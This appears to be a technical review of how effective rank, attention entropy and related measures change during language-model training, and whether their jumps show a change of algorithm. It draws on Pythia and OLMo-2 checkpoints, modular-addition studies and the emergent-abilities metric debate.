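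In the first phase, which Li and colleagues call "warmup", the representations quickly collapsed onto a few directions. In the second, "entropy-seeking", the effective rank grew by a factor of two to three. In the third, "compression-seeking", it fell again as variance concentrated in the strongest directions. They found the same sequence in intermediate layers and with other texts, passage lengths and sample sizes.

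The agreement between Pythia models of different sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. The OLMo-2 models are a better test, since they were trained on different data and have a somewhat different architecture. However, their early collapse is hard to date because, according to *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026), there are no public OLMo-2 checkpoints between step 0 and step 300. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B still tended to repeat a word or phrase over and over, much like the early checkpoints that Gopalani and Hu examined.

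### N-gram statistics and trivia questions

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens. To find out what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared them with an "∞-gram" model, which predicts text purely by counting. It looks for the longest ending $s$ of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the training data, and then counts what came next:

$$P(y \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\text{count}(s\,y)}{\text{count}(s)}$$

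Suppose the text ends with "the river that flows through Vienna is the", and the training data contain "through Vienna is the" four times but never the longer "flows through Vienna is the". If "Danube" came next in three of the four cases, its probability is 0.75.

The researchers had both kinds of model assign probabilities to the correct answers in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities, which is 1 if both models rank the answers in the same order. The matching ending was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases and at most five in 89%, so the correlation mostly measures agreement with the statistics of short phrases.

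In five Pythia models, this n-gram agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then leveled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly around when the n-gram agreement leveled off, so most of the gain came during the compression. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learn short phrases first and later how to combine information over longer stretches of text.

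Scores on the two tests may rise at different times for a simpler reason. On SciQ, a model only has to prefer the right answer to three wrong ones, so partial knowledge helps. On TriviaQA, it has to produce the answer, and many of the facts are probably rare in the training data. TriviaQA accuracy could therefore rise late and suddenly even if the model hasn't learned a new way of using the context. Plotting the probability the model assigns to the correct answers during training would show whether it was improving gradually.

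The n-gram agreement doesn't identify an algorithm either, because a model that looks up facts in some other way could still rank common answers above rare ones, as an n-gram model does. Park and colleagues used a stricter standard, in which a formula has to reproduce a network's predictions.

### A toy model with frequent and rare tokens

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a much simpler model. Let $F$ be a matrix of representations, with one row for each training example, and let $W$ be the final matrix, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The logits are $FW$, and training minimizes cross-entropy. If $A$ contains the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, gradient descent changes the two matrices according to

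$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A$$

where the dots stand for rates of change and $\eta$ is the learning rate. It follows that $F^\top F$ and $W W^\top$ always change at the same rate. If they start out equal, they stay equal, and $F$ and $W$ share the same singular values. Each singular value then grows according to

$$\dot\sigma_k = g_k \sigma_k$$

where $g_k$ measures how strongly the prediction errors push along direction $k$. A frequent token appears in many examples that push the same way, so the model learns to separate frequent tokens first.

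Once the frequent tokens have begun to separate, their representations spread out, the predictions become more confident and the effective rank rises. The rare tokens separate last. Because there are fewer dimensions than tokens, they have to reuse existing directions, and most of the new variance goes into the strongest one. The following invented numbers for two directions show the effect:

| Stage | Variance, direction 1 | Variance, direction 2 | Effective rank |
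|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent tokens begin to separate | 1 | 0.1 | 1.36 |
| Representations spread out | 4 | 3 | 1.98 |
| Rare tokens separate | 20 | 6 | 1.72 |

Both variances grow throughout, so "compression" does not require any direction to shrink.

Both conditions are necessary. When Li and colleagues made all tokens equally frequent, or gave the model enough dimensions, the effective rank rose steadily and leveled off. This makes sense because when tokens are equally frequent, no group is learned later than the rest, and when there are enough dimensions, tokens learned later can be represented in separate ones. Real language models typically meet both conditions, since their tokens differ greatly in frequency and far outnumber the dimensions of their representations.

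But the growth formula alone doesn't explain the compression. If $g_k$ is the same for two directions, both grow by the same factor and the effective rank doesn't change. For the rank to fall, the stronger direction must also have the larger $g_k$. This happened in the simulation, but the proof doesn't establish that it must. The proof also assumes that learning one example never affects the predictions for another, which is unrealistic for language.

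The toy model is in effect a negative control for changes in algorithm, though Li and colleagues don't emphasize this. It has no attention and no layers that could form a circuit, and throughout training it computes its answers by multiplying by a matrix and applying softmax. Its effective rank still rises and falls. Learning frequent tokens before rare ones is enough to produce this pattern, so the same pattern in a language model is weak evidence of a new algorithm.

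### Looking for an algorithm behind the phases

The early collapse happens while the learning rate ramps up from zero, so it could reflect the optimizer's schedule as much as anything the model learns. Training the same model with a ramp twice as long would show whether the timing of the collapse depends on the ramp.

Later in training, OLMo-2 7B went through further expansion and compression. If expansion meant learning short phrases, each new expansion should bring another rise in n-gram agreement, but Li and colleagues report n-gram agreement only for Pythia. They describe their findings as primarily correlational and did not analyze how any model computed its answers before and after a phase.

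The correlations are also hard to interpret. Across checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.64 to −0.89 in the Pythia models and was −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B. But accuracy improved both while the rank rose and while it fell, so the sign depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. In a separate experiment on OLMo-2 1B, Li and colleagues used checkpoints over which the rank increased with further pretraining.

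Billa found the same collapse and recovery in three Pythia models, using seven small sets of prompts. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the rank changed about 49,000 steps before the model learned a logical deduction task, while easier tasks had no such gap. As in Billa's small transformers, an early change in rank will precede any ability that takes long enough to learn. Billa notes that the measure can detect a reorganization but can't identify which circuit is forming.

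The prompt sets also limit the comparison between models, because the number of prompts caps the effective rank. The sets contained 200 prompts for arithmetic, 26 for logical deduction and 16 for in-context learning. Billa reports correlations above 0.92 between the smallest and largest Pythia models at 71 of 72 checkpoints. The correlations were calculated at each checkpoint, which suggests that they run across the prompt sets. If so, the different set sizes could explain much of the agreement.

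The effective rank of weights is just as loosely connected to performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measured it for the matrix that produces the logits. Lower loss generally went with higher rank, but many models with nearly the same loss had very different ranks. Some 4-million-parameter models with low weight decay performed well at extremely low rank, though storing their weights at lower precision made them much worse.

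### Removing the strongest directions

An intervention by Li and colleagues gives a further reason for caution. They removed the strongest directions from the representations, or kept only those, and measured accuracy on SciQ, where guessing gives 25%:

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
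| Pythia 6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over the whole spectrum, so researchers should prefer measures that use all of it, such as effective rank. But effective rank weights each direction by its variance, so the strongest directions can still dominate it. Suppose that 10 of a model's 2,048 directions share half the variance evenly, and the rest share the other half evenly. The effective rank is 286. If the top 10 grow until they hold 70% of the variance, the effective rank falls to 91, even though the variance in the other 2,038 directions has not changed.

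The compression phase is this kind of shift toward the strongest directions, which the models did not need for SciQ. Some of the compression may therefore have little to do with the answers. The poor results with only 10 of the 2,048 directions are less informative, because so little is left that any other 10 might do just as badly. SciQ is also the wrong test for the most interesting claim. Repeating the experiment with TriviaQA, at checkpoints before and after the peak in rank, would show whether the compressed directions contribute to the late gain in accuracy.

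### A phase diagram for Pythia-1.4B

If the three phases reflect a few large changes in the model, other measures should change at the same times. Pythia-1.4B allows a comparison because two other groups studied its checkpoints in 2026.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, described the representations of a document by two numbers at each layer:

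$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr} C^2}$$

$C$ is the covariance of the token representations within the document, and $\delta$ is the difference between the document's average representation and the average over other documents. Documents are easy to tell apart when $u$ is large. $d_C$ is the participation ratio within a document. As a document passes through the layers, its values of $u$ and $d_C$ trace a path in the plane. In eight trained models, the paths ended in the same small region, called the "working phase". In most of the 156 networks with random weights, the paths drifted away from this region.

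At step 256 of Pythia-1.4B's training, almost none of the measurements from the deeper half of the layers lay in this region, but at step 512 the vast majority did. Over the same interval, the "inertia", which measures how much of a path's movement in one layer carries over to the next, dropped from about 0.5 to near zero. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition.

The jump appears in two measures from one training run. Its width is unknown because the Pythia project released no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, when the model trained on about half a billion tokens. The share of measurements in the region could jump because many documents crossed its border at about the same time. The inertia is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where the border lies. A third quantity, the rate at which neighboring paths draw together, turned positive after the boundary but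 did not jump.

At step 0, 89% of the untrained network's measurements already lay in the working region, but Song and colleagues assigned the network to the other phase because its paths were still drifting. A rule based only on the region would have detected two transitions, one out of the region and one back in.

The diagram supports the three phases Li and colleagues described. In Pythia-1.4B, $d_C$ fell sharply, recovered, and declined again late in training. Li and colleagues measured variation between passages, while $d_C$ describes variation between tokens within a document, so the pattern isn't specific to one way of building the matrix.

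### When attention entropy falls

In *S3*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured attention entropy in the same model. They gave every checkpoint the same ten passages of 1,024 tokens, taken from another model's solutions to competition math problems. Average entropy fell only during about the first 2% of training, or 2,900 steps. It then stayed close to its final value, with no visible change corresponding to the late compression.

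A smaller Pythia model gives a closer view of the early fall. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tracked attention entropy by layer in Pythia-160M, as a share of its maximum:

| Step | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Layer 1 was still at 0.98 at step 1,000 but fell to 0.82 by step 4,000. A single date for the whole model would hide this delay. In every layer Xiang measured, the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention up to step 1,000, so attention sinks can't explain the early fall.

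Xiang also found a change in how the model carries information forward. Xiang gave the model two different prompts followed by the same text and measured how quickly the difference between the two sets of representations faded. After $t$ tokens, the difference was roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, where this $\alpha$ is a rate of forgetting. In layer 11, $\alpha$ rose from 0.41 at step 128 to 0.68 at step 512. If the text after the prompt were ten times as long, 39% of the difference would remain at step 128 and 21% at step 512.

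The faster forgetting began when later tokens became less effective at passing on information from the prompt. Xiang tested the role of attention by raising the prompt's attention scores to offset its shrinking share of the growing text. At step 512, this reduced $\alpha$ in layer 11 from 0.67 to 0.13. The experiment reveals more about how the model works than the fall in entropy does, but it doesn't identify a procedure for predicting the next token.

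Some fall in entropy is almost inevitable. An untrained model's attention scores are nearly equal, so its attention is nearly even. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) shows that a head can't give a share of $1-\epsilon$ to one of $N$ tokens unless its highest and lowest scores differ by at least

$$\ln\frac{(N-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

An attention head must score one token about 9.1 higher than each of the others to give it 90% of its attention among 1,024 tokens. How soon the scores can spread that far depends partly on the learning rate of the query and key weights and on the design of the MLP blocks, so the training settings partly determine when the effective rank falls.

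### Do the measures agree?

The dates from the Pythia models are as follows:

| Model | Change | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | Attention entropy falls in layers 3 and 12 (Xiang) | 128–512 |
| 160M | Forgetting of the prompt speeds up (Xiang) | 128–512 |
| 1.4B | Paths enter the working region and inertia drops (Song and colleagues) | 256–512 |
| 160M | Attention entropy falls in layer 1 (Xiang) | 1,000–4,000 |
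| 1.4B | Average attention entropy reaches its final level (Ma and colleagues) | by about 2,900 |
| 1.4B | Dimension within documents declines again (Song and colleagues) | late in training |

Several measures changed before step 512, and so before induction heads form in these models at around step 1,000. The measures agree only coarsely, because different events can fall between the same two checkpoints. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* places the first change earlier, at steps 32 to 64, and divides Pythia's training into five phases instead of three. It tracks how much of the variance in the representations lies between categories, so the timing of the first change and the number of phases both depend on the measure.

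Later in training, the measures do not change together. Average attention entropy was nearly constant during the compression, the gain on TriviaQA, and most of the growth of function-vector heads, which began at around step 16,000. Xu's counts suggest that attention sinks also kept spreading through Pythia 1B long after step 2,900, which should have lowered the average entropy further. The discrepancy may be due to the two studies using different models and inputs, or the average may have stayed level because some heads sharpened while others spread out. Measuring the entropy of each head would show whether the heads offset each other in this way.

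A flat curve may also result from a software error. In an earlier version of the analysis in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, all eight "checkpoints" of Pythia-2.8B were actually the final model, because the loading code returned the same weights each time without warning. The researchers noticed only because nothing appeared to change during training. Comparing the weights of the loaded checkpoints takes little time and shows whether this has happened.

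### Changes after pretraining

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, also changes effective rank. In Tülu 3.1 8B, a model built on Llama 3.1, Li and colleagues found that the rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and during training on pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition math problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. Rank does not always rise during fine-tuning. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a collapse that grows with the number of tokens in each stage. Attention entropy can barely change even when behavior changes a lot. Ma and colleagues compared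 two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. That version averaged 70.3% on five math competitions, compared with 54.1% for the other, and its responses were 2.4 times as long. The average attention entropy in the last four layers was 0.878 with the long reasoning and 0.873 without it.

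## The cases compared: when a jump shows a change of algorithm

A jump in effective rank or attention entropy is evidence of a new algorithm only if several other things are also true. They form a chain, and a gap anywhere in it leaves room for another explanation:

1. Resolution: the measure changes quickly compared with the rest of training, in a single run and on evenly spaced checkpoints. Otherwise the jump may come from the plot or the checkpoint schedule.
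2. Controls: the measure does not jump in runs where the algorithm stays the same. Otherwise weight decay, the learning rate or a few very large activations may explain it.
3. Seeds: if the network learns the task earlier or later in another run, the jump moves with it.
4. Interventions: the same change to the network's internals has a different effect before and after the jump.
5. Identification: researchers know which procedure the network follows on each side.

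The chain supports two separate claims, that the algorithm changed and that the measure detects such changes. Identifying the procedures used before and after the change would establish the first claim, even without a measure. The second claim also needs controls and multiple seeds, because a measure that jumps in every run can't distinguish runs in which the algorithm changed from runs in which it didn't.

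In the table, "open" means that none of the experiments discussed so far settles the point:

| Case and measure | Resolution | Controls | Seeds | Interventions | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, rank of transformer weights | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Modular addition, entropy of representations | partly | no | yes | open | partly |
| Matrix completion, loss | yes | open | open | yes | mostly |
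| Sparse linear map, entropy of two heads | yes | open | open | open | partly |
| Copying in Pythia, probability of the right token | partly | open | partly | yes | partly |
| Induction heads in small models, loss | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| Induction heads in Pythia 1B, rank of head outputs | partly | no | open | open | partly |
| List sorting, circuit rank | yes | no | open | open | same procedure on both sides |
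| Pretraining, rank of representations | yes | no | open | open | no |
| Image classifiers, class separability | no | open | no | open | no |

No case completes the chain of evidence. The rank of the weights in modular addition comes closest, because Mehendale and Chopra had frequent checkpoints, networks that only memorized, held-out seeds and a count of the directions that the outputs depend on. Nanda and colleagues identified the later algorithm in a very similar transformer, but how the network stores its memorized answers is known in less detail. The rank also falls fastest after the network has generalized, so it is more useful for confirming the change than for predicting it.

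Matrix completion has the clearest evidence of a new algorithm, but the jump there is in the loss, so it is little help in judging whether rank or entropy would have detected the change.

### False alarms

Of the steps in the table, controls fail most often. Circuit rank fell in a list-sorting network with only one head, where work could not be divided between heads, and entropy fell in an MLP that never generalized. A toy model without attention reproduced the rise and fall in rank seen in pretraining.

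A measure can also follow generalization closely but have little to do with the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31. They applied the participation-ratio formula to the sizes of the neurons' outgoing weights instead of to a spectrum. The result is 1 if all 256 neurons in the first hidden layer have equally large outgoing weights, and close to 0 if a few neurons dominate.

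In ordinary training with Adam, this ratio was 0.997 when the network had just memorized its training data. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, it had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 in all five seeds, and it hardly changed afterwards. The network therefore concentrated its computation in fewer neurons as it generalized, but these runs alone don't show that generalizing requires this.

Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients of the neurons' incoming weights to the same length. The networks still grokked, but the ratio ended at 0.99. Test accuracy was slightly lower, at 97.6% instead of 99.8%. Networks trained with and without rescaling used the same Fourier algorithm, and a fitted trigonometric formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly in both. Switching to the rescaled gradients after grokking also spread the computation over more neurons, without lowering test accuracy.

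The concentration arose because weight decay opposed each neuron's gradient. Neurons whose gradients were too small to offset it ended up nearly unused. Comparing seeds could not have revealed this, because the optimizer received unequal gradients in every ordinary run, so the gradients themselves had to be changed.

### Clock and Pizza: equal accuracy, different algorithms

Measures can also fail to show a difference between algorithms. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely both added modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, and the other had its attention fixed to weight all tokens equally.

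The difference is easiest to see on a 12-hour clock, where 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies on a line through the center at 15°. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies on the same line, as does the midpoint of 6 and 7, because all these pairs add up to 1. The network then doubles the midpoint's angle with the help of absolute values:

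$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

Pizza has a weakness that Clock lacks. Modulo 12, the numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, so the midpoint can't distinguish the sums 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some are close, and the network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and the Clock network 100%.

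They also defined two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between an output's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings. Pizza averages two points, which treats both inputs alike, so it should score close to 1. The Pizza network scored 0.99 and the Clock network 0.33. Distance irrelevance measures how much of the variation in the correct answer's logit remains among pairs of inputs that are equally far apart. It was 0.17 for Pizza, whose confidence depends on that distance, and 0.85 for Clock.

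Effective rank could not replace these measures because it can be the same for both algorithms. In idealized versions with a single circle, Clock combines two inputs into the point at their summed angle, and Pizza combines them into their midpoint. Over all pairs of inputs, each algorithm's outputs have equal variance in two perpendicular directions, so the effective rank is exactly 2 for both. Pizza's extra factor shortens some of the vectors, but it reduces the variance equally in both directions. With five equally strong circles, both algorithms would have an effective rank of 10.

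Trained networks behave similarly. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two published networks and looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons that share one frequency. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in these inputs.

Attention entropy is not much better. It would separate these two networks, but only because one of them has uniform attention by design. Suppose a head in an ordinary transformer gives 70% of its attention to one input and 30% to the other. Its entropy is 0.61 whether the split is fixed or switches sides depending on the numbers. Only the switching head's output depends on a product of information from both inputs, which Clock needs. A measure of how much a head's attention changes from one pair of inputs to another could detect the switching.

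Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that there are two algorithms. They trained 703 networks for each of four architectures and found that networks with learned attention and with uniform attention combined their inputs in almost the same way. Neither of the two measures from 2023 always separated the architectures. They argue that Clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally in practice.

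Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares Clock and Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order, one using a linked list and the other a queue. A programmer may or may not call these programs the same algorithm, depending on the level of detail. Effective rank doesn't match either view well. It misses the difference between Clock and Pizza, but it would clearly separate both from an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, because that MLP uses four equally strong directions per frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all these networks as computing the same map in different ways.

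Researchers who claim that an algorithm changed should therefore specify the level of description. For example, others can test the claim that the correct logit no longer depends on the distance between the inputs, whatever they call the two procedures.

### When the score creates the jump

Researchers usually compare a measure with a jump in performance, but that jump may itself be misleading. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many such abilities appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them. Both papers compare models of different sizes, but the argument about scoring applies equally to checkpoints of one model.

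Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
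| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

If $p$ rises steadily from 50% to 99%, exact-match accuracy stays low for more than half of the rise and then rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls linearly. A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model that gets half its tokens right would score zero about 91% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly, and larger test sets showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

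Effective rank and attention entropy are continuous, so this objection doesn't apply to them directly. It does apply to thresholds on them, such as a count of attention sinks, and to the events researchers try to match these measures with. But a smooth score is not evidence that the algorithm stayed the same. In the transformers trained on Markov chains, the loss fell slowly while recall replaced estimation.

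### Objections to the metric argument

Some researchers have replied by questioning the smooth metrics. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the number of wrong tokens correlates poorly with exact-match accuracy, which is usually what people want to predict. For example, a model unscrambling a word can put most of the letters in the right place without finding the word.

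*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar objection to the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always gives option A 100% has an average score of 1.5, and a model that always gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. The second score is much better, even though neither model's probabilities depend on the question. A smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper reports that thresholds remain on two collections of exam questions even with continuous metrics.

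*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, still show jumps when the metric changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relies on simultaneous jumps during training in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. These are useful evidence against an artifact of one metric, but weaker evidence of an internal reorganization, because a single change in the model's text can affect both measures.

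Zhao and colleagues trained addition networks that differed only in their random seed. Performance was often bimodal, with one cluster of successes and one of failures, even when measured by a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of an answer. If one smoothly improving probability fully explained these results, networks of the same size should form a single cluster that gradually moves upward.

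Zhao and colleagues found the same in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output matrix, then continued training from 80 seeds on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every model scored close to zero. At 10% the models split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. The loss on the questions was also bimodal at 10% (p < 0.001), while the loss on ordinary text formed one cluster. The split mostly reflected whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, so it is not evidence of a new way of reasoning.

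A grammar experiment comes closer to showing a difference in algorithm. The networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My dog can swim" into "Can my dog swim?" A network can fit these examples by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. For "My dog that can swim has eaten", only moving the main auxiliary gives "Has my dog that can swim eaten?" Most six-layer networks followed the main-auxiliary rule on every test sentence, but some followed the first-auxiliary rule every time. Most three-layer networks got around 70% right, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently.

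The results partly reconcile the two sides. A curve that follows one network per size can jump because a larger network happened to succeed where a smaller one failed, even though the chance of success rises gradually with size. But the gap between successes and failures is real and remains under better scoring. The clusters describe finished networks, so they don't show how abruptly any single network changed during training.

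Bimodality is useful for research on checkpoints because networks that fail despite having the same data and settings as those that succeed are the closest negative controls available.

### A procedure for a model with no known algorithm

A researcher about to train a model may not know what algorithms it will learn. Nanda and colleagues suggest developing general measures on many small models that researchers understand, then applying them to large ones. Testing each measure on the small models first would show how often it gives a false alarm or misses a change.

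The researcher should fix the probe inputs before training starts. They should include ordinary text, tasks with known answers, and inputs on which plausible methods would disagree, like the sentence about the dog. Numbers take up much less space than weights, so it makes sense to compute the measures every 100 steps and save the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data every 1,000. The log should contain:

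- the loss and the probability of the right answer, separately for each task;
- the effective rank of the representations at several layers, with and without centering, from both the singular values and their squares;
- the effective rank and overall size of the main weight matrices;
- the entropy of each attention head, with and without the first token, and how much its attention varies between inputs;
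- the learning rate and the size of the gradient.

When a measure jumps, the researcher can resume training from the last checkpoint before the jump and save the weights every 10 steps. If the jump then stretches over hundreds of checkpoints, the change was gradual. The researcher can also repeat the measurement with more probe inputs to check for sampling bias.

The next step is to try to produce the jump without the learning. One way is to train on randomly shuffled labels, which Mehendale and Chopra found also set off their early-warning signal. Another is to change the length of the learning-rate warmup, the weight decay or Adam's $\epsilon$. If the jump shifts when these settings change but performance doesn't, the optimizer is the more likely cause.

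The number of seeds needed depends on how often training fails. If one run in five fails, a set of five seeds contains no failures about a third of the time, and a set of ten contains none about a tenth of the time. The researcher should choose the measure and its threshold on some of the seeds and test them on the rest. For a model too expensive to retrain, several short runs can branch off from a checkpoint before the jump, each with the data in a different order. Agreement between these runs is weaker evidence than agreement between seeds, because the runs share everything before the checkpoint.

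The interventions require one checkpoint from just before the jump and one from just after. Baherwani and colleagues inserted later attention maps into the earlier model. It also helps to insert earlier maps into the later model, and to remove the same head or direction from both checkpoints. The results are much easier to interpret if the researcher repeats each operation on randomly chosen heads, and on two checkpoints equally far apart with no jump between them. The researcher should choose the heads using one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

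Identifying the algorithms takes the most work. A good test is to write down a candidate procedure for each side of the jump, find inputs and interventions that should give different results under the two candidates, and record the predictions before running anything.

Few projects will get through all of this, but each stage supports a claim of its own:

| Evidence so far | What the researcher may claim |
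|---|---|
| Dense checkpoints from one run | The measure changed quickly between two stated steps |
| Negative controls as well | The change goes with learning the task, not just with the optimizer or the probe inputs |
| Several seeds as well | The measure tracks the event, and leads or lags it by a stated number of steps |
| Interventions before and after | The network relies on different components or information than before |
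| Both procedures identified | The algorithm changed, at a stated level of description |

The algorithm can also change without a jump in any logged measure. An attention head can switch from the wrong token to the right one while its entropy stays constant, and two ways of adding can have the same rank. Researchers should therefore regularly test the model on inputs for which plausible algorithms would give different outputs, even when no measure has changed.
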